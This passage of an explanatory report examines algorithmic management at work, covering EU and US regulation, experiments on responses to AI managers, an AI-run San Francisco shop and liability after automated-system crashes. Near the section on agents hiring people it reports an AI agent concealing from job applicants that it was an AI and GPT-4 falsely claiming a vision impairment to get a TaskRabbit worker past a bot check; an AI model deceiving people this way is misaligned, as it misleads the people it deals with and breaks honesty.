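Survey evidence is consistent with this. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a recent Eurofound study that links algorithmic performance monitoring with more job strain, exhaustion and work-family conflict. The Nordic union members in the FEPS survey reported less autonomy, heavier workloads, more stress and more worry about losing their jobs.

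Neither finding proves that the software caused the harm. Call centres and warehouses were stressful before they had it, and employers under pressure to cut costs may both buy monitoring software and reduce staff. Stressed workers may also notice monitoring more. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same workers before and after their employer installed the software, preferably alongside similar workers whose employer did not.

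Employers are much more optimistic. In the Eurobarometer, 75% of firms said they believed AI and algorithmic management would improve job quality. That could be true of some tools, such as scheduling software that accommodates requests for days off. But the firms are predicting the effects of software they buy, and the complaints come from the workers managed by it.

### What it does for firms

The case that software raises productivity is strongest where it solves a coordination problem. Thomas Hubbard (2003) estimated that on-board computers that let dispatchers locate and redirect American trucks raised the use of trucks that had them by 13%. Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger (2016) found that UberX drivers in Los Angeles had a passenger for 64% of the miles they drove, compared with 41% for taxi drivers. They credited the matching software, but also Uber's size, its flexible supply of drivers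 and inefficient taxi regulations. Gains like these don't require anyone to work faster, because drivers spend less of their time driving empty.

Monitoring can also raise revenue. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants whose owners had installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7%, far more than the stolen sums could explain. The researchers concluded that most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour. Workers also benefited in this case, because waiters' tips rose.

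Each of these studies covers one industry and one kind of software. Broader figures are less specific to management. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, finds that AI adoption is associated with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. A firm can automate its invoices without using software to manage anyone, so this finding does not show whether algorithmic management raises productivity.

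Firms might keep the gains and avoid some of the strain if they consulted workers first. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consultation preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. If this holds more widely, it weakens the argument that worker involvement slows innovation. Consultation might work because workers can point out problems early. A picker, for example, knows which aisle is always blocked and can say so before the software routes people through it.

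Three firms are a small sample for a general rule, however, and Germany is an unusual place to test it. German works councils, which employees elect, have a legal right to share in decisions about technology that can monitor staff. Managers there are used to negotiating over such systems, and workers have reason to believe their objections will count. The results might be quite different at a firm that held only one meeting, a week before it switched on its software.

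### Managers who pass on the decisions

Algorithmic management also changes the work of supervisors. Suppose a warehouse system flags a picker for falling below the target rate and drafts a warning, which the picker's supervisor has to deliver. The supervisor did not set the target and may not know how the system calculated the rate, but the picker will ask the supervisor to explain it. *Pomoni on algoritmi* (Demokraatti, 2026) describes European workplaces where, at worst, even a worker's own supervisor can't explain the grounds for a decision.

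In an early example, Amazon's warehouse tracking system could generate warnings and dismissals for low productivity without a supervisor's input, Colin Lecher reported in the Verge in 2019. Amazon said supervisors could override the process. At a Baltimore warehouse, the company dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year.

When software issues warnings to workers, a supervisor may step in only in exceptional cases. Letting a warning stand takes no effort, while cancelling it takes time and probably a written reason. If the system flags 12 people in a shift and each case takes 15 minutes to look into, investigating them all takes three hours. The supervisor's bonus may also depend on the department's average rate, which is another reason not to intervene.

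But supervisors often know things the system doesn't, such as that a conveyor jammed or that the picker had spent the morning training a new colleague. This information is especially useful because it explains the low rate and the supervisor can check it. Employers who want supervisors to use it need to give them time and avoid penalising them for overriding the system.

In the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, managers said that algorithmic management tools often improved their decisions and job satisfaction, but they also complained that it was unclear who was accountable, that they could not easily follow the tools' logic, and that workers' health was poorly protected. Their belief that they decide better is weak evidence that they do, since people often misjudge how well they use a machine's advice. Their complaints are more informative, because managers who like the tools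 have no obvious reason to make up problems with them.

The Eurobarometer's most reassuring result is that 90% of firms said people take the decisions and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. But the survey's definition of algorithmic management includes tools that recommend while a person decides, so a supervisor who passes on all of a tool's warnings unread would count as a person taking decisions.

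### What platforms in Europe must do

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. It goes further than the general rule on automated decisions in EU data protection law, because it bans software from making some decisions at all. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

For other decisions, the software may act first. The platform must tell workers which automated systems it uses and what data and criteria they rely on. It must explain individual decisions on request, and give written reasons if it suspends someone or refuses to pay them. A worker who contests such a decision can have a person review it, and the platform must reply within two weeks. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its systems affect working conditions.

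On the imaginary Friday, the rider would still have got the same job offers, 24 minutes and €5.20. But the rider could have learned beforehand how refusals affect shifts, and a person would have had to look at the strange position signal before the account was locked.

The directive also requires platforms to employ enough overseers, with the training and authority to override automated decisions, and forbids platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. The warehouse supervisor lacked these conditions. However, the directive does not set a minimum time for each case, so a platform could technically comply by employing someone who confirms a suspension every 20 seconds.

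Courts may not accept a company's claim that its staff reviewed decisions made by software. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's claim that its staff had reviewed decisions to deactivate several drivers. It held that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, so the decisions were automated under existing data protection law. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

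The directive also bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state and from collecting data while workers are not working or offering to work. Trade unions had complained about both practices. Euronews (2025) reported claims by Jarc, a union official, that some algorithms collected data on mental health and that platforms tracked people after they logged off.

Finally, the directive uses control to determine who counts as an employee. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, national law must presume that the person is employed unless the platform proves otherwise. A company that sets the price, pace and penalties for its riders will therefore find it harder to argue that they are self-employed. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as self-employed.

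In German food delivery, riders may work for a subcontractor while the platform's app organises their work (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). Bronowicka and Kocher favour banning subcontracted labour in the sector. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, has also suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that only four did so in time. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before the deadline, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, lists those three and Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. In the 23 late countries, a rider generally can't rely on the directive in court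 against a private company, although data protection law still applies.

### The argument over everyone else

The directive does not protect a warehouse picker or an office worker whose employer is not a platform. The AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used to manage staff. But it puts fewer duties on the employers who use such systems than on the companies that supply them, as Pape (2026) notes in *Towards a quality jobs act*. The Act does not cover software too simple to count as AI. Data protection law covers more systems, but, as Aloisi and De Stefano point out, an employer can handle personal data properly and still set targets that nobody can meet.

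The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act to close some of these gaps. According to the Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the act aims to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring. The consultation of unions and employers ended on 28 September. At the end of November, the commissioner in charge, Roxana Mînzatu, still hoped to adopt the proposal in early December. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether the act would be one directive or several laws.

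Employees are unlikely to get new rights soon in either case. The European Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and five years later most member states had not put it into national law.

In its January reply to the Commission, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) asked for legislation on algorithmic management based on what it calls the "human in control" principle (ETUC, 2026). According to industriAll Europe, when the second consultation opened in July, the ETUC said the proposals were not ambitious enough and warned that non-binding measures would not bring the change workers need.

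Aloisi and De Stefano, who are labour lawyers, want employers to assess the risks before introducing a system, remain responsible for software they buy, and suspend systems that do harm. They think workers should have a right to independent human review. They also want unions to bargain over whether and how a firm introduces a system, because workers who hear about it shortly before installation can no longer influence it.

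BusinessEurope, which represents employers, argues that job quality in Europe is already good by world standards and hard to measure. According to Pape, it also warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine negotiations between employers and unions. In the Eurobarometer, 49% of the smaller firms surveyed named legal uncertainty as a barrier to using AI.

The employers' concern about overlapping rules is reasonable. A firm that uses one program to schedule shifts may already have to consult data protection law, the AI Act and national labour law. But legal uncertainty is also an argument for a single clear set of duties. If people really take the decisions in 90% of firms, as the firms say, the rule the unions want, which would require this, should change little there beyond the paperwork. It would mainly burden firms where the human decision is a formality.

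A better objection is that requiring a human decision can delay urgent suspensions. A platform that receives a credible report of an assault needs to suspend the driver at once. The directive allows this if a person makes the decision, but the platform then has to pay someone to be available overnight. That cost would be harder for a small firm to bear than for Uber.

### What American states have done

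The United States has no federal equivalent of the Platform Work Directive, so states have been writing their own rules. The most direct attempt was California's SB 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a person would have had to review its output and gather other relevant information, such as a supervisor's assessment. Employers would also have had to tell workers about the systems in use.

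The legislature passed the bill in 2025 despite opposition from business groups, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. Newsom agreed that workers needed protection from misuse but objected that the bill imposed broad notification requirements even on firms using innocuous tools. His objection applies more to the notices than to the ban on firing workers by software alone, which a narrower bill could have kept.

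Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and has banned uses that discriminate. Laws that Colorado passed in 2024 require, among other things, that ride-hailing and delivery companies explain why they deactivate a worker's account.

A California law in force since 2022 requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of every quota they must meet, and forbids quotas that prevent them from taking breaks, using the toilet or working safely. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws. California's warehouse law can make an impossible target illegal, while SB 7 would have let an employer dismiss a picker for missing one as long as a person had reviewed the case.

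## How do people respond to orders and judgements from a machine?

A law can require a person to review a dismissal, but workplace software also issues thousands of small instructions and ratings that no one reviews. Workers themselves decide whether to follow, ignore or dispute these. If they submit more readily to a machine than to a human boss, employers could get the same work for less money, and workers might put up with treatment they would not accept from a person.

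### A pay cut that caused little resentment

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft. The 382 participants repeated a production task under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture of the two. The researchers made sure that participants had a realistic idea of their own skill, so that they could judge whether a poor rating was fair.

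The AI manager was trained to judge work using principles that people had defined. It consistently gave lower ratings, and it cut wages by 40%, yet the experiment found no loss in workers' motivation or sense of fairness.

Dong and colleagues traced this to a weaker emotional response. A worker who gets a low mark from a human manager may feel insulted, and then complain, slow down or leave. Managers who expect such reactions have a reason not to mark too harshly. An AI manager seems impartial, so its low marks cause less anger, and the employer has less reason to hold back. Dong and colleagues call the possible result "silent exploitation". This can happen even if the AI isn't impartial. Employers choose the principles it applies and could make them stricter, while workers might not blame anyone for the lower pay.

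The workers under the AI also earned less, so the best test of the explanation would include a human manager who paid equally little. A loss of motivation could also have gone undetected. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would reliably detect only differences of more than about 0.35 standard deviations. Participants also don't live on what they earn in a Minecraft experiment. In a real workplace, people compare payslips, and workers who learn that colleagues under a human manager earn two-thirds more may no longer accept their lower pay calmly.

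### People who pushed back

Wikipedia's volunteer editors reacted quite differently to ClueBot, a program that judges their edits and reverses those it classifies as vandalism. Thatcher and other researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders while the site was deciding whether to approve the bot. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports that the bot was catching about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism at the time. That figure does not measure how often the bot reverses good edits, which matters most to an honest contributor.

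In response to editors' objections, the developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgements. Thatcher calls this process a "bot-human-bot negotiation". The study is better evidence of how objections changed the bot than of how the average editor felt, because public debates mostly record people who care enough to take part.

Paid employees have less room to negotiate, but they can still respond badly to a machine's judgement. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which a large financial services company randomly assigned 265 employees to get feedback on their work from either an AI or a human manager. The company also randomised what it told them about the source, so some employees thought a manager had written the AI's feedback, and others thought a manager's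 feedback came from an AI.

This design separates the quality of the feedback from its reputation. Employees who actually got their feedback from the AI performed 12.9% better than those who got it from managers. The AI identified more mistakes and made more recommendations for correcting each one. But employees who were told that their feedback came from an AI performed 5.4% worse than those told it came from a manager, regardless of who wrote it. Surveys suggested that this was because they trusted the feedback less and worried more about being replaced.

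If the two effects multiply, employees at a company that uses AI feedback and discloses it would still perform about 7% better than employees at one that uses managers (1.129 × 0.946 = 1.068). They would perform better still if the company lied about the source, but Tong and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose and limits of the AI instead. They also found that disclosure did less harm among employees who had been at the firm longer, and suggest giving AI feedback to veterans and human feedback to newcomers. That might protect performance, but newcomers, who have the most to learn, would get the less detailed feedback.

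### What might explain the difference

| | Minecraft workers | Wikipedia editors | Finance employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine did | Rated their work and set their pay | Reversed their edits | Pointed out mistakes and suggested remedies |
| What they could lose | Some earnings from an experiment | Work they had chosen to do | Possibly their jobs |
| What they could do about it | Work less hard | Argue for new rules | Disregard the advice |
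| How they responded | Little emotion, no measured loss of motivation | Objections that changed the bot | Lower performance if told the source was an AI |

One likely explanation is that the stakes differ. A finance employee who learns that an AI can assess their work may worry that an AI will soon do it, while someone playing Minecraft for a few payments has no such worry.

The studies also measured different things. Dong and colleagues looked at motivation and fairness, while Tong and colleagues looked at performance. A worker can feel calm about a machine's criticism and still learn little from it because they don't trust it, so both results could hold in the same office.

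People's responses may also depend on whether objecting achieves anything. Wikipedia's editors had a public process for deciding what the bot could do, which gave them, as a group, some change authority over it and made arguing worth their time. A delivery rider with only a web form has much less reason to argue, and an employer could easily mistake the rider's silence for contentment. No study has varied the stakes, the disclosure and the means of appeal together, so these explanations remain guesses.

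*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,505 people played an online puzzle game in groups and were told that an AI manager would award a bonus to the best player. In the first experiment, those who did not win rated the manager lower on every measure, including fairness, trust and willingness to work with it. Whether they won accounted for roughly 5% to 8% of the variation in ratings, more than anything else the researchers changed. But every manager was an AI, so the experiments cannot show whether losers would have resented a human more.

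A more worrying finding is that losing players judged the manager less harshly if a short text had described it as confident and good at solving problems. The effect was small, explaining 1% to 2% of the variation. But the winner had been chosen at random, so the flattering description had made people more willing to accept a verdict that had nothing to do with their performance. The effect was weaker in the second experiment, where players saw a face instead of a text.

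### Following the robot, refusing the boss

A worker who accepts a bad rating is tolerating something a machine has already done, whereas obeying a machine's order means acting on it. In the best-known experiment on such obedience, people were alarmingly willing to comply. For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room. For about half, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled there. Later, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the participants came out, the robot was pointing towards a back exit they had never used, away from the marked door they had come in by.

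All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. In a follow-up with six people, the robot pointed to a dark room whose doorway was partly blocked by furniture. Two tried to go in, two stayed beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them, and two left the way they had come.

This looks like automation bias, since the participants had evidence that the robot was unreliable. They may also have assumed that a university would not put a dangerous robot in a burning building, or suspected that the fire was not real. Either belief would make following the robot more reasonable. But people in a real fire might also assume that the robot was safe, because the label "emergency guide" suggests that somebody has tested it.

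*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 people in total. Participants were consistently less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one, including in an experiment with real money at stake. Responses also varied with participants' age and their tendency to comply without dissent. The first experiment suggested that the overall gap arose because participants saw less of a mind in the AI.

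These findings fit together if people treat machines as sources of information more readily than as bosses. People in the smoky corridor needed to find the exit, and the robot appeared to know where it was. An unethical instruction depends on the supervisor's authority to give it, and an AI may have less authority. But the experiments also differ in many other ways, including time pressure and danger, so it would be risky to rely on workers to refuse a machine's improper orders. An employer could also have a human supervisor pass the order on, as warehouse supervisors already do with warnings drafted by software.

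### How much say workers want

Some people are happy to let a machine organise their work, like the participants in the Lego factory who preferred the robot to do the scheduling. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University asked 1,500 American workers about their preferences for 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated each of their tasks on a five-level Human Agency Scale, which runs from the AI doing everything, through an equal partnership, to the task requiring a person's continuous involvement.

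Workers welcomed automation for about 46% of the tasks, often because it would free time for more valuable work. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary. The survey dates from the first half of 2025. As agents improve, experts will probably consider less human involvement necessary, which would widen this gap unless workers also come to want less.

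Many people who are willing to work with AI don't want to take orders from it. In a 2025 survey by the software company Workday, 75% of respondents were comfortable working alongside AI agents, but only 30% were comfortable being managed by one. Workday sells software for managing staff and agents, and many of its respondents were decision-makers rather than ordinary employees, so the gap between the two answers is more informative than either figure. A Pew Research Center poll published in 2023 found that 71% of American adults opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, while 7% favoured it.

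Surveys like these ask what people would choose, but employers usually make the choice. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who already used AI systems that someone else had set up, and found that they wanted different things depending on who held the authority:

- **Doctors** kept the final say and wanted explanations that helped them check the AI's suggestions. One radiologist described people as "still the gold standard".
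- **Bank staff** passed on loan decisions made by an automated system. They wanted reasons they could give to customers, and alternatives to offer them.
- **Workers whose tasks or shifts came from software**, including staff at a chain, wanted to inspect and challenge its patterns over time, since a single odd shift says little about whether the system is fair.

Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these wishes are, but they suggest that the same explanation won't satisfy everyone. A confidence score might help the radiologist, but it would be of little use to a loan officer who has to defend a decision to an angry customer without being able to change it.

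### The shop with an AI manager

Most of this evidence comes from short experiments or from systems that do only part of a manager's job. Since April 2026, a few people in San Francisco have worked at Andon Market, a shop where an AI agent called Luna does nearly all of that job. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras.

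Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input. When Luna got stuck, it asked "the Board".

Luna also wrote the staff handbook. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports. But the handbook dropped out of the agent's memory. One worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but formally recorded only six of the late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder.

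The worker disregarded other instructions too. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card, then withdrew its approval, and the worker bought them anyway. On another occasion, Luna told the worker to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. Luna had the authority to direct staff but, without a body, could not physically stop them from leaving.

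The dismissal took several steps:

1. Staff at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was "really the right fit".
2. Luna found the handbook and recommended a formal warning.
3. A staff member pointed out that the worker had already received warnings.
4. Luna went through the worker's record and recommended dismissal. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
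5. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

The second and third steps, which Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also describes, make the outcome look less like Luna's own decision. The lab raised the question, supplied a missing fact after the first answer, and accepted the second. Luna also left the conversation with the worker to a person, according to Pirate Wires (2026). On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, the dismissal was at level 4, where the computer suggests an option and people decide and act. Perrigo's (2026) headline, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, suggests something closer to level 7.

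| Kind of authority | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Giving staff daily instructions and writing their rules | Luna |
| Spending the shop's money | Luna, within its budget |
| Recommending a dismissal | Luna, after the lab raised the question |
| Final say over the dismissal, and carrying it out | People at Andon Labs |
| Change authority over Luna's role | Andon Labs |
| The legal duties of an employer | Andon Labs |

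The workers' contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Stan (2026) argues in *The AI store manager fired its first human* that this employment structure keeps the experiment safe. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, but that he considered this dismissal warranted. Petersson also thought that a human boss would have acted much sooner.

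In this shop, at least, the AI manager's usual fault was leniency. TechFeed reports that Luna and another of the lab's agents, Mona, which runs a café in Stockholm, had earlier approved all 26 requests for time off and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. A lenient manager can still harm staff. Luna also approved shifts on seven consecutive days, which may have broken California labour law.

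Andon Labs later replayed the dismissal with seven AI models, three times each. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and more capable models did so more consistently, but GPT-5.6 Terra never did. With so few runs, a model that recommends dismissal half the time would still have a one in eight chance of recommending it in all three. The replays also tested what models recommend when asked, whereas Luna's problem was that it did not raise the matter unprompted.

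In the search for a replacement, the recommendations depended heavily on the prompts. All 21 replays recommended hiring an applicant who had missed the first interview. After the lab reminded the models about the dismissed worker's behaviour, 18 of the 21 recommended checking references first. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. The lab then required at least one reference, and the applicant did not get the job. Whoever decides what to remind the agent of, and when, has considerable control over its staffing decisions, even if the agent writes every recommendation.

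The human staff disagreed about working for Luna. One told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described the manager as "a damn near non-entity". Others called reporting to an algorithm "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which retold TIME's report. A handful of people with guaranteed pay can't represent workers in general. But the first employee's remarks suggest that people might also stay calm under an AI manager because they don't take it seriously. They would probably not stay calm if the manager learned to enforce its rules.

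Andon Labs gains publicity from each of these stories. Petersson has also warned reporters that developers are training models to be more ruthless in pursuing goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The shop was still running in December, when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) showed a screen there listing Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer than the two models reported in August.

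### Agents that hire people for a task

Agents also hire people for one-off jobs that the agents can't do themselves. Before the shop opened, Luna found painters on the review site Yelp and sent them an inquiry, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets people list their skills and rates so that AI agents can search the listings and book them. When Reece Rogers of WIRED tried it that month, much of the work on offer was publicity for AI start-ups. There is little independent evidence of how much real work agents commission this way, and a long list of people willing to be hired shows only that workers are available.

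The person hired may not know who is giving the instructions. Luna chose not to tell some job applicants that it was an AI when it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. In an earlier safety test, in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had some help from researchers in asking a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

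In an experiment by Tong and colleagues, people worked less well when told that an AI was assessing them, which suggests why concealing an AI's role might be profitable. An agent instructed to make a profit may conceal that it is an AI for the same reason, unless its developers forbid it. A worker who knows that the client is an AI agent can ask which person or company is behind it before starting work, and can find out who will pay if the agent changes its instructions halfway through.

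## Who answers for the outcome when authority is shared?

When a bank's program wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant may blame the clerk who signed the letter, the manager who set the lending policy or the firm that wrote the software. Each can blame someone else. The clerk followed the program's recommendation, the manager relied on the clerk to check it, and the firm sold a program that was only supposed to advise.

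*Behind Human Error* (2010), by David Woods and colleagues, describes an authority-responsibility double bind, in which a person has to answer for an outcome but lacks the authority to do what they think the situation requires. Automation can create this bind even when the operator's job description stays the same. The machine's designers choose what it detects, what it recommends and how much of its reasoning it displays, so much of the real authority moves to them, while the operator remains responsible for the outcome. This breaks the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, though the operator may still have the final say on paper.

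Operators can get into trouble whether they follow the machine's advice or override it. A bank can fault a clerk for failing to check a bad recommendation, or for ignoring expert advice by overriding a good one. Woods argued in the 1980s that people in this position tend to either accept or reject everything the machine proposes, and neither habit makes use of their judgement.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI's advice on treatment. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care. Participants blamed doctors less for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. But doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar reduction in blame. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid being sued therefore has some reason to follow the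 AI's advice. However, the participants read a short story, while a real jury would hear days of evidence about why the doctor made the decision.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what the system did. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator protects the reputation of the system and of the company behind it.

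Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although poor design had made it harder for the operators to understand what was happening.

Philosophers have also worried about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine's behaviour is so hard to predict that nobody can fairly answer for it. Elish's worry is nearly the reverse, that someone will answer for it whether or not that is fair. To claim that a person served as a moral crumple zone, one must show both that they took the blame and that they had less control than the blame implies.

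### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

| Time before impact | What happened |
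|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| Over the next 4 seconds | The classification kept changing, and each change erased the record of her movement that the software needed to predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent, then waited one second, a delay Uber had added to reduce false alarms |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert and began to slow |
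| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez took the wheel |

Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing the road away from a marked crossing. The company had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to stay off whenever Uber's software was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone and spent most of the last few seconds looking down.

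The safety board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

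The criminal blame fell entirely on Vasquez, the nearest person, as Elish's idea predicts. But she had more control than the idea suggests. She had a working brake pedal and full authority to use it, and her job was to watch the road. The Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

On the other hand, Uber had assigned one person to hours of uneventful monitoring, which people do badly, and had removed both the colleague and the backup brakes that might have compensated for a lapse. Vasquez deserved part of the blame, but she was also a crumple zone, taking blame that belonged to Uber.

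### A jury divides the fault

In a later case, a jury could split the blame. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

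Tesla asked for a ruling in its favour without a trial, but in June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) sent the case to a jury. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the court held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective. In August the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

| Damages | Full amount | Tesla's part |
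|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Total** | **About $329 million** | **About $243 million** |

Tesla owes only 33% of the compensation, because that was its share of the fault. McGee had already settled with the victims. The jury imposed punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, on Tesla alone, so the company has to pay far more than its share of the compensation.

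The victims' lawyers argued that the car lacked software to keep drivers from using Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to check that McGee was watching the road, and automatic brakes that could respond to obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately.

In a motion to the trial judge, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee was the only cause of the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. The company added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Business groups supporting Tesla warned in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that brakes that respond to objects beside the road would make false braking more likely.

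These replies are strongest against the argument about braking. A driver who presses the accelerator is giving an order, and that order usually overrides emergency braking. The replies are weaker against the other two features, which would have acted earlier. If the car had refused to engage Autopilot on that road, or had detected that McGee was looking away, he might not have felt safe enough to reach for the phone. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, which is sharply critical of the company, blames Tesla's marketing for his belief that the car would protect him.

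Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

Much of the appeal concerns the $200 million in punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. That doesn't follow, because punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved, and a company can behave very badly while causing only a third of an accident. Whether Tesla behaved that badly is a separate question, and Tesla cites a Florida appeals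 court that rejected punitive damages in a similar Autopilot case.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes. Under that limit, Tesla would pay a total of about $170 million. Tesla had asked Judge Bloom for deeper cuts, to a total of about $46 million, if the finding of liability stood, but the judge denied the motion.

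### A change, or different facts?

In the Tempe case, the driver was convicted and the company was not charged. Seven years after that crash, a jury in another case ordered a company to pay $243 million. These two outcomes alone do not show that the law has begun to move blame from drivers to manufacturers.

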